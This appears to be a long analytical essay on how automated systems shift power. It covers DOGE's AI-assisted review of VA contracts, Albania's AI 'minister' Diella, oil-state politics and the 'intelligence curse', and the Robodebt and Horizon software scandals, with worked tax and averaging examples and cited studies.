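| Services that the VA's own employees could easily provide | Cancel |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion programmes | Cancel |

Lavingia's vague instructions to cancel remote or easily replaced services influenced the results most. The model marked contracts for internet connections because they were several layers removed from patient care. It marked more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA employees could do the work, although the department had a hiring freeze and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs. It also marked many audits, despite a long list of audits to keep.

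In one case, the model found none of the requested details and recommended cancelling the contract for lack of evidence that it involved essential care. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. A person who knew nothing about a contract would probably look it up or ask a colleague, but the program had no such step, so missing information counted against the supplier.

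The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A public database already had the correct figures. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said VA staff later corrected them.

Some of the bias towards cancellation came from the way people revised the program. ProPublica found that every clarification based on past mistakes addressed cases where the model had marked too few contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that the program was not aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have added a correction for cases like the ceiling lifts.

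### What officials did with the list

Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the marked contracts at the top. He said nobody cancelled a contract "without human review", and compared blindly following his code to driving into a lake while following a map. The VA said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for analysing blood samples. The program may not have caused these cancellations. The department had announced 585 other cancellations on 5 March, before Lavingia arrived (Department of Veterans Affairs, *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts*, 2025), and officials could have chosen some of the two dozen for other reasons.

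Human review at the VA was weak even before the agency had an AI tool. Staff had at most 255 characters to justify keeping a contract, according to an internal email. Records described in a *New York Times* report carried by The Spokesman-Review show that staff often objected that contracts paid for vital work, and leaders cut them anyway. Two hours after the VA's secretary announced nearly $2 billion in cuts in February, the acting head of its health service asked colleagues to reconsider more than 100 of the cuts.

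Two senators asked the VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate the cancellations, including the use of AI, and the result came out in September 2026. According to a summary on the blog Bureaucracy Times, *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), officials received 1,049 contract actions on 21 February 2025 and had less than 11 hours to review them, get approval and report back. This works out to one every 38 seconds for the whole department, although several offices shared the work. Some offices missed the deadline, and one director said that DOGE representatives and VA advisers ordered the cancellations to go ahead regardless. The review was nominal at best, and it took place almost a month before Lavingia wrote his program.

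*VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reported that the VA terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions that the inspector general examined. A contract can include several actions, such as separate orders. If the count of 435 is complete, the department terminated at most about a fifth of the contracts that the program had marked, though it may have let others expire. This is fairly good evidence that officials did not simply approve the list.

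*VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) puts the value of the terminated contracts at about $1.1 billion, far below the $120.9 billion the department first reported. A VA dashboard had valued one $74 million contract at more than $21 billion, so ordinary software and hurried staff could also make large errors. The inspector general found that contracting officers had generally followed the rules for ending contracts, though this doesn't show that cancelling a particular contract was wise. VA officials said the terminations had done no harm.

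### Who gained discretion

Lavingia and his DOGE colleagues gained some of the discretion that had belonged to VA staff who knew what the contracts were for. Normally, a hospital manager would have to justify ending a useful contract, but once the program marked it, someone had to justify keeping it, often with little time. Lavingia could influence which contracts were at risk even without the power to cancel them himself.

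Lavingia never defined "core medical" services, so the model applied whatever meaning its training suggested. It classified internet service as something hospitals could do without, although neither Lavingia nor anyone at the VA had decided that. A reviewer could catch a mistake that obvious, but a plausible mistake about an obscure laboratory contract would be much harder to notice.

Senior officials still made the final decisions, and their reasoning was harder to examine than the program. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who had decided to end a contract. Lavingia published a version of his code with Musk's approval, and contractors wrote to him asking why they might lose their work. He lost his job after talking to a magazine about it. He later said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025) that he was surprised by how efficient the government already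 was.

In Albania, most discretion over tenders seems to have stayed with the officials who already had it. If Diella does start evaluating bids, some of it will pass to AKSHI and the prime minister's office. A human procurement minister could refuse an improper instruction from Rama, resign or talk to prosecutors. Diella can do none of these unless someone at AKSHI makes it possible. Replacing the minister with Diella would therefore remove one of the people whose cooperation a corrupt prime minister would need, which is the loss of implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. It would also remove a person who might be corrupt. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on whether independent auditors can inspect the system.

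### Lepore's artificial state

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, worries more about companies than about prime ministers. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) argues that private firms are taking over the machinery of politics. Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’* describes her subject as the digital communications infrastructure that has come to control public life. She blames a very small number of "merchant princes", according to Shelf Awareness' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). She calls the result "automatocracy", or rule by automation, which Kirkus Reviews' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) explains as government by computation, prediction and persuasion.

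Both governments depended on private technology. Diella uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and Lavingia chose a model based on what the VA had already bought from OpenAI. A businessman ran DOGE, which recruited from private companies. Lavingia compared it to placing volunteers from the management consultancy McKinsey in government agencies, according to Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025).

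There is no sign that OpenAI or Microsoft chose which contracts to cancel or which bidders should win. Firms with VA contracts stood to lose business. In both countries the main beneficiaries were political leaders and their appointees, who could use AI to bypass or overrule other officials. Lepore's phrase "government without humans", quoted in the publisher's description on NetGalley, fits neither case well. At the VA, people wrote the AI's instructions and decided which results to act on, and in Albania people apparently still do nearly all the work on tenders.

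Her argument is mainly about how companies influence what citizens see and believe, so two spending systems test only a small part of it. Suppliers could also gain more power later. If the VA dismissed the staff who understand its contracts and relied on one company's model to manage those contracts, that company could raise its prices or change how the model worked, and the department would struggle to object.

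Lepore also thinks that people can dismantle the artificial state, as they dismantled feudalism and slavery. Lavingia's program would be easy to remove, because the VA managed its contracts without it until March 2025. Rama could dismiss Diella now with little effect on tenders. Replacing AKSHI would be much harder, because Albanians rely on its websites to get everyday public services.

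## Oil states: how governments behave when they do not need their people's taxes

Albania and the United States used software in a few spending decisions, but both governments are still funded mainly by taxes that people pay. Governments funded by oil come closer to showing what happens when a state does not need its people's work. Since the 1970s, oil has helped dictatorships survive, though there is little evidence that it destroys established democracies. AI profits could do more harm than oil, because oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials.

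### What rulers needed from their people

Rulers came to share power partly because they needed things only their people could supply. The sociologist Charles Tilly made this argument in 1990, and Kulveit and colleagues build on it. A king at war needed money and soldiers, and the people who supplied them could ask for something in return. Later, states that competed in industry needed educated workers, which gave them a reason to fund schools. Even collecting taxes depends on most people paying without resisting.

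A rentier state gets most of its income from resources and only a little from taxes on its people's work. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited an influential book on such states in 1987. In Beblawi's definition, the money comes from foreigners, goes directly to the government, and takes only a few people to produce. The ruler of such a state can leave most people untaxed and buy the loyalty of the army and the leading families.

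In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could put many more governments in this position. They think powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people earn them money and because people can threaten their hold on power. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears. Parents may still want human teachers, but the government would no longer earn back what it spent on them.

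The curse should be visible in where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if AI companies' share of government revenue rose towards the levels oil supplies in these two countries.

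### A worked example

Suppose a country produces 100 units a year. Workers receive 60 and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40 and pay 15%. Then automation cuts the workers' share to 10 units, while output and tax rates stay the same.

| | Labour receives 60 | Labour receives 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from labour | 18 | 3 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 13.5 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 16.5 |
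| Labour's part of revenue | 75% | 18% |

The government now has much less reason to spend money on workers' skills. A school programme that costs 0.8 units and raises wages by 5% used to bring in an extra 0.9 in tax, so it paid for itself. After automation it brings in only 0.15, so the government loses money on it, though the children may benefit as much as before.

The government is also poorer, whereas an oil discovery makes a government richer. To get back to 24 units it could raise the tax on capital to 23.3%, or wait for output to grow by 45%. Raising the tax on wages would not be enough. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can collect from labour, as a share of output:

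$$\max \frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here *α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If *ε* is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5 units to about 9. Even with the 13.5 from capital, that leaves the government short of 24. The government would then have to turn to the owners of the machines, and the outcome would depend on whether they can refuse.

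### What oil does to democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated this equation:

$$\text{Regime}_{i,t} = a + b_1\text{Oil}_{i,t-5} + b_2\text{Minerals}_{i,t-5} + b_3\log\text{Income}_{i,t-5} + b_4\text{Islam}_i + b_5\text{OECD}_i + b_6\text{Regime}_{i,t-5} + \text{year effects}$$

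Oil is the value of a country's fuel exports five years earlier, as a percentage of GDP. The other terms allow for wealth, religion, membership of the OECD, how democratic the country already was, and worldwide events such as the end of the Cold War. The estimate for *b*₁ was −0.0346, so a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points. Metal exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them first.

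Oil did less damage in richer countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. If its income per person was $800, it would lose 0.93 points, but at $8,000 it would lose 0.16.

Ross found weaker evidence for the tax explanation than for his overall result. When he added the share of revenue that came from personal and corporate taxes, oil's estimated effect on democracy shrank by only 17%. Adding government spending reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. The benefit of taxation for democracy also faded when he allowed two or three years for it to appear. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes, found that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts but little pressure for democracy. Oil may therefore affect democracy largely through something other than low taxes, which weakens any forecast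 about AI that rests on tax revenue alone.

Another problem is that oil countries may differ from others in ways that the equation leaves out. Comparing each country with its own past removes lasting differences such as geography. When Ross did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, as he acknowledged in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) built *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* around this objection. Using data going back to 1800, they looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Only eight became less democratic as resource income rose, 19 became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no resource curse when they used statistical models that compared each country with itself over time.

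Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to reply that countries produced almost no oil for most of those two centuries. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

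Oil's effect on democracy appears after that change. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, non-producers did so more than twice as often as producers, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. Many oil countries did become more democratic in those years, but more slowly than the rest of the world. Haber and Menaldo found no resource curse because they compared each country with its own past.

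This reply is convincing about the timing of the effect but less convincing about its size. On a scale from 0 to 100, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by one point if the increase came in 1980 and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures understate the effect on dictatorships, because the averages include democracies that oil does not seem to harm. They also say they cannot prove that the transfer of profits to governments caused the break.

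Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, examined autocracies and democracies separately, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. The data include 121 changes from autocracy to democracy and 72 in the other direction. Greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic, and the effect accumulated over time. Resource dependence made no appreciable difference to whether democracies survived.

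Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, reached a similar result with a different method. They compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mixture of countries that had no similar oil shock. The mixture had matched the country before its rate of oil discoveries peaked. After the peak, democracy ended up 8% lower on average than in the comparison, but India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, suffered no significant harm.

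Reviews of the literature mostly support the narrower claim. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied by region and institutions. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Some researchers still find no lasting effect.

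### Norway and Oman

When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, adds that its courts worked, its officials were rarely corrupt and its press watched the government closely. Norwegians could therefore argue about the oil money through institutions that already answered to them. The state put much of the money into an investment fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

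Omanis had no such institutions. When Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, the country was desperately poor, and nobody could vote him out if he kept the oil money for himself. He spent much of the money on public services anyway. Child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, slightly over $8,000 a year, and its dictator also took power in the 1970s. Infant mortality there was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

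The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat of one, as Oman's did, built welfare states to prevent it. Omanis became much healthier without gaining the power to remove their ruler, which resembles relative disempowerment. Most people in Equatorial Guinea still live in abject poverty, which is closer to absolute disempowerment. If Eibl and Hertog are right, people without votes can still get a share of resource income as long as they can credibly threaten to revolt.

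### How AI profits differ from oil

People in today's democracies would start with the vote, as Norwegians did, which is the best reason to doubt that AI revenue would make their governments behave like Oman's. But Norway's government has always needed its people. Oil provides about 30% of its revenue, most of the rest comes from the wider economy, and Norwegians still staff its hospitals and army. In the mid-1990s fuel exports were worth 13% of Norway's GDP, compared with 46% of Kuwait's, and none of the ten most oil-reliant states on Ross's list was a stable democracy. The finding that democracies survive oil therefore comes mostly from countries that did not depend on it very heavily, and it shows little about a democracy in which labour provides 18% of the revenue.

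AI companies are also more mobile than oil fields. Wiens and colleagues follow a theory that democratic institutions began when rulers accepted limits on their power so that people with movable wealth would lend to them and pay tax. A ruler who owns an oil field has little need for such a bargain. A data centre is about as fixed as a refinery, but its owner can transfer the rights to an AI model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and record the profits there. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies already do this with other digital assets.

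A government that lived on AI taxes would therefore have to keep the companies' owners content. This could restrain a would-be dictator, since the companies might leave if he threatened to seize their property, but it would do little for people with no capital to move. Parliaments that represented only property owners were once common, and the same bargain could produce something like them again, perhaps without changing who can vote.

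AI could reduce a government's dependence on its people further than oil does, most of all by automating the police and army. Iran spent much of its oil wealth on its military before 1979, but in the revolution that year the army declared itself neutral and the Shah's government fell. He had weapons, but he still needed soldiers willing to use them on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues see two safeguards in human security forces: individual soldiers can refuse an order, and a government cannot badly mistreat the part of the population it recruits them from. Drones, and software that identifies organisers before a protest starts, would weaken both safeguards.

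In Oman, fear of revolt seems to have pushed the government to provide for its people, as elections did in Norway. Advanced AI could remove that pressure. Drago and Laine expect that a government with it could detect nearly all serious threats and defeat an armed uprising, and so would have no reason to buy off its people. They may be overestimating the technology. People would also have to maintain and command an automated force, and they could turn on the ruler, but a coup by a few technicians would not make the government depend on the public again.

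Ownership matters too. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect dictators only once their governments received most of the profits. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, and nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese. Most other governments would be in the position of an oil producer before the 1970s, or of a country with no oil. In the worked example, if foreign companies received half of capital's 90 units and paid no local tax, revenue would fall to 9.75, less than half of what it was before automation, and the government would be short of money for patronage as well as for schools.

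In countries that have AI companies, the owners may be more of a danger than officials. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an unlikely but catastrophic case in which a few AI companies absorb much of the economy and merge with the security services. They could then punish a foreign country or a rival firm by cutting off its access to AI. Oil exporters have used embargoes in a similar way, but their customers could look for another seller. Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy, which would help by giving AI customers other suppliers too.

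### Taxing AI and sharing its profits

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. If the tax is 10% and a customer's use costs $1, the company owes the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, wherever the company keeps its servers or records its profits. That would help the governments left with 9.75 units in the example.

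To stop companies from under-reporting, the cloud provider that runs the model would check the number of tokens from outside. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's internal workings. The method does not yet cover people who run a model on their own machines. The same sentence can also take more tokens in one language than in another, so the rates would have to vary.

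A more serious gap is that the proposal would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging firms from investing in AI. An insurer that replaced 500 clerks with a model would owe nothing on the model's work. Advocates of a "robot tax" want to remove the tax advantage that software has over paid staff, but a tax that exempts business use would leave it in place.

Even a tax that fully replaced the lost revenue would leave a political problem, because the government would depend on AI use instead of its people's wages. This is the situation that Drago and Laine fear. Irwin and colleagues therefore want countries to pass such taxes early, while governments still have reason to care about the people who would benefit. These laws would help, however, only if later governments kept them.

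Public ownership is the other main proposal. A government could buy shares in AI companies, as Norway's fund does with companies around the world, and pay the income to everyone equally. If such a fund owned a third of the capital in the worked example, it would receive 30 units a year before tax. That is three times what people earned from work, so nobody would need to go hungry because a machine had taken their job.

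The usual objection to paying people from a public fund is that they would depend on whoever controls it. An employer who cuts wages risks losing workers, but people living on a public payment have no work to withhold. Drago and Laine make this point about welfare under dictators, who can return to repression once the threat of revolt has passed. They also doubt that payments would start at all, because a country that taxed its AI companies to fund them might fall behind one that did not. Carvalho likewise sees no reason why an elite that no longer needs workers would support a basic income. Shares that people owned would be harder to take away than an annual payment, though a government could still tax or seize them.

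Pensioners are a partial answer to this. They do little paid work and many live mainly on public money, yet democratic governments are usually afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. But pensioners also have allies whom the state still needs, since today's workers expect to draw pensions themselves. If almost everyone lived on payments from the fund, few workers would be left to take their side.

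Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful. According to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay responding to them, they want to avert AI catastrophes, spread AI's abilities so that individuals stay productive, and make institutions more democratic. The essay argues for permanent citizens' assemblies, with members chosen by lot, because elections may not be enough. AI companies would find it harder to cultivate these members than professional politicians, who have long careers. The assemblies would still need officials to carry out their decisions, and police who would not help a government ignore them.

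## Robodebt and Horizon: public systems defended after their faults were known

People on benefits, like the citizens of an oil state, have little tax or work to withhold from their government. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme nicknamed Robodebt to demand money from about 433,000 current and former recipients. Government lawyers had warned against the scheme's method of calculation before it was introduced. In Britain, the state-owned Post Office relied on faulty accounting software called Horizon to prosecute people who ran its branches. Both systems were ordinary software, much simpler than modern AI, and neither did anything to stop people switching it off. Officials, executives and lawyers kept them running, and rules about evidence and appeals made that easier.

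### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, while employers reported each worker's annual pay to the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated people involved in Robodebt, the scheme spread a person's annual pay evenly over 26 fortnights. It then flagged any fortnight in which this average was higher than the income the person had reported.

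Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She earns A$26,000 in the year, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
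| Income assigned by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the assigned income | A$50 | A$50 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$450 |

The alleged debt is A$5,850, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but this doesn't help her because she claimed no benefit then. The method is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year, and people who move on and off benefits rarely do. Deanna Amato, whose court case later ended the scheme, had worked full time for the first half of the financial year, before her studies began. According to the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy, she told a public inquiry that the error was obvious.

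For years before Robodebt, Centrelink had compared its records with tax data and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, decided whether Centrelink had really overpaid the person, and left the rest because checking them cost too much. The automated scheme could send 20,000 notices a week, so it reached many people whose cases staff would previously have thought too weak to pursue.

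Averaging was not new. Scott Morrison, who was the minister for social services when the scheme began and later became prime minister, points to evidence that officials had long used the method (Morrison, 2026, *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*). But Robodebt made it the default for anyone who did not send in proof.

This moved the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient. Centrelink asked people to show that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded repayment if they failed to. Some alleged debts dated from 2010–11, longer ago than the tax office asks people to keep records, and the notices didn't explain how the debts were calculated. A casual worker might have to find payslips from a café that had since closed. An Australian Senate committee noted the incentive this created, since the agency recovered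 more money when people found it harder to prove their income.

According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment in which Beach (2026) approved the final settlement, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each. It deducted money from later benefits, seized tax refunds and took money from bank accounts. Beach also referred to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt.

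### What kept it going

The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was in charge of benefits policy. In November 2014, Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The budget proposal that went to a committee of senior ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The committee approved the proposal, which was one of 51 on social services. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

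The 2015 budget included A$1.5 billion in expected recoveries from the scheme. A minister who stopped it would then have had to find that money elsewhere or admit to a larger deficit. In the preface to the later public inquiry's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the inquiry's head described how far public servants would go to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". The 2018 budget extended the scheme to 2021 to recover another A$373 million. By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million to recover A$785 million, a gain of only A$179 million before it had to repay most of what it had recovered.

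By the end of 2016, newspapers were running many stories about false debts. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. A deputy secretary at Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The department handed over the 2014 advice but falsely said the scheme had changed since then. It also supplied new advice supporting averaging, which a lawyer had written under pressure. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. Human Services resumed it, and officials could now cite the Ombudsman's conclusion when answering critics.

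Some staff objected. Colleen Taylor, who worked at Human Services, tried without success to raise concerns within the department in 2017. She could see what was wrong with individual debts but had no power to decide them differently.

Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous first-tier decisions rejected averaging. The government neither appealed against these decisions nor changed its method. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher tier, which published its rulings. First-tier decisions stayed private, so a win cancelled one person's debt, but people who received notices later had no way of learning about it.

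Losing in this way cost the agency little. If it sent out 10,000 false demands for A$2,000 each, and 100 people appealed and won, it would lose A$200,000 and could still collect A$19.8 million from the others.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against Robodebt five times. The New Daily (2024) reported his testimony that he then lost his post. Other members could easily have concluded that he lost it because of his rulings, though the order of events doesn't prove this.

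In 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version. One of its lawyers later agreed at the public inquiry that the department would leave unfavourable advice in draft. The government did not ask the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior legal advisers, until 2019, and that September he advised that parts of the process broke the law.

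### What ended Robodebt

Amato had by then taken the government to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. In November 2019 the government agreed to a court order that her debt was invalid. It also stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. Hundreds of thousands of other debts were based on the same calculation, so the concession undermined them too. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million.

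A law firm, Gordon Legal, had meanwhile brought a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. The firm's reasonable costs were A$8.4 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Few people with a A$2,000 debt could have paid that alone, but divided among the 394,000 people due a share of the settlement, it came to about A$21 each. The firm had agreed to be paid only if it won, and the court thought the case would probably never have started otherwise.

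That settlement added A$112 million to the refunds. The judge called the scheme a massive failure of public administration. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and cited an old saying that a stuff-up is usually more likely than a conspiracy.

The government elected in 2022 set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, which can compel people to give evidence. The commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the new prime minister, Albanese, quoted its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

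With this evidence, Gordon Legal challenged the 2021 settlement and added a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million. About 125,000 people will share it, with payment due before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. After the litigation funder takes A$35 million, the average payment will be roughly A$3,500. Most of the difference between the two settlements seems to come from what the claimants could prove, so concealment had kept compensation low as well as prolonging the scheme. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

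Few officials suffered serious consequences. The public service's watchdog fined or demoted several but dismissed none. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It later reversed that decision, and in March 2026 it found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because a criminal court could not have used key admissions made to its investigators. Neilson (2026) reported in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* that a staff member alleged in July that the benefits agency had mistreated her for taking part in the Royal Commission.

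The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, many aimed at the obstacles that had delayed correction. Under these, departments would finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, and the tribunal would publish significant first-tier decisions. Agencies would disclose the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that outside experts could examine them, and a public body would have the power to audit them. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations it counted, at least in principle, but in March 2026 an independent member of parliament was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions (Chaney (2026), in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

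### How Horizon's faults became convictions

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run Post Office branches under contract. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu, to record their transactions and work out how much cash each branch should hold. If a customer deposited £2,000 and a fault made Horizon record the deposit twice, the accounts would show £4,000 coming in when the till had received only £2,000, and the branch would appear to be £2,000 short.

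The Post Office told subpostmasters that their contracts made them responsible for shortfalls. An honest subpostmaster who could not find the error behind a £2,000 shortfall could pay the money herself, and perhaps pay again the next month. She could sign accounts stating that the cash was there, which allowed her to keep trading but was the crime of false accounting. Or she could report the shortfall and risk suspension, an audit and a charge of theft, because Horizon's error looked like evidence that she had taken the money.

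Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases itself, using the right of private prosecution, so the supposed victim also investigated the crime and decided whether to charge. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. She had to pay the Post Office £36,000 that she did not owe. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010, when she was eight weeks pregnant. When Lee Castleton refused to pay, the Post Office sued and bankrupted him. The public inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

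Subpostmasters in theory had more implicit control than benefit recipients, because the Post Office could not run its network without them. But the Post Office could easily do without any one of them, and it told many that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. Their trade association, which might have brought them together, gets most of its money from the Post Office and defended the software for years.

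### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this rule burdensome and no longer useful. Parliament repealed it in 1999, the year the rollout of Horizon to Post Office branches began.

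Prosecutors still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but a defendant who blamed Horizon first needed some evidence of a fault. Most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's error records, which defendants could not search. Misra's lawyers asked for more of these records and did not get them.

The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability. Suppose that among 10,000 branches, 20 subpostmasters steal from the till in a given year and software faults create false shortfalls at another 30. Horizon's accounts are then correct for 99.7% of branches, and an expert could truthfully call it reliable. Yet 30 of the 50 shortfalls, or 60%, are false. A court needs to know how often the software is wrong in cases like the defendant's, and a general assurance that it works provides almost no information about that.

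Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and sometimes did, but the Post Office insisted for years that this was impossible. Its denial increased suspicion of subpostmasters by implying that nobody else could have altered their accounts.

In July 2013, independent accountants hired by the Post Office reported faults in Horizon. The same month, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose faults he knew about. This advice could have helped convicted subpostmasters challenge their convictions, but their lawyers did not receive it until 2020.

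### From the judgment to the 2024 Act

Alan Bates lost his branch in 2003 over a false shortfall. He formed a campaign group with others in his position in 2009, but their group action, which 555 people eventually joined, did not reach the High Court until 2017. In March 2019 they won most of the first main trial, which dealt with their contracts. The Post Office then asked the judge, Peter Fraser, to step aside. He refused, and a senior judge, Peter Coulson, turned down the Post Office's request to appeal. As late as November 2026, *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur* (Rose, 2026) reported on a suggestion that Coulson had turned down the request because the two judges were friends.

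Mr Justice Fraser ruled in December 2019 that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had just settled for £57.75 million, about £104,000 per claimant, but legal and funding costs took most of the settlement.

The ruling did not overturn any convictions. Each convicted subpostmaster still had to appeal, and many did not want to go back to court. Fewer than 100 had succeeded by January 2024, when ITV showed a drama about Bates's campaign. Public anger prompted the government to respond within days, and in May Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in a single Act. The High Court judgment had not brought this about in four years, and few victims of faulty software can count on a popular television drama to publicise their case.

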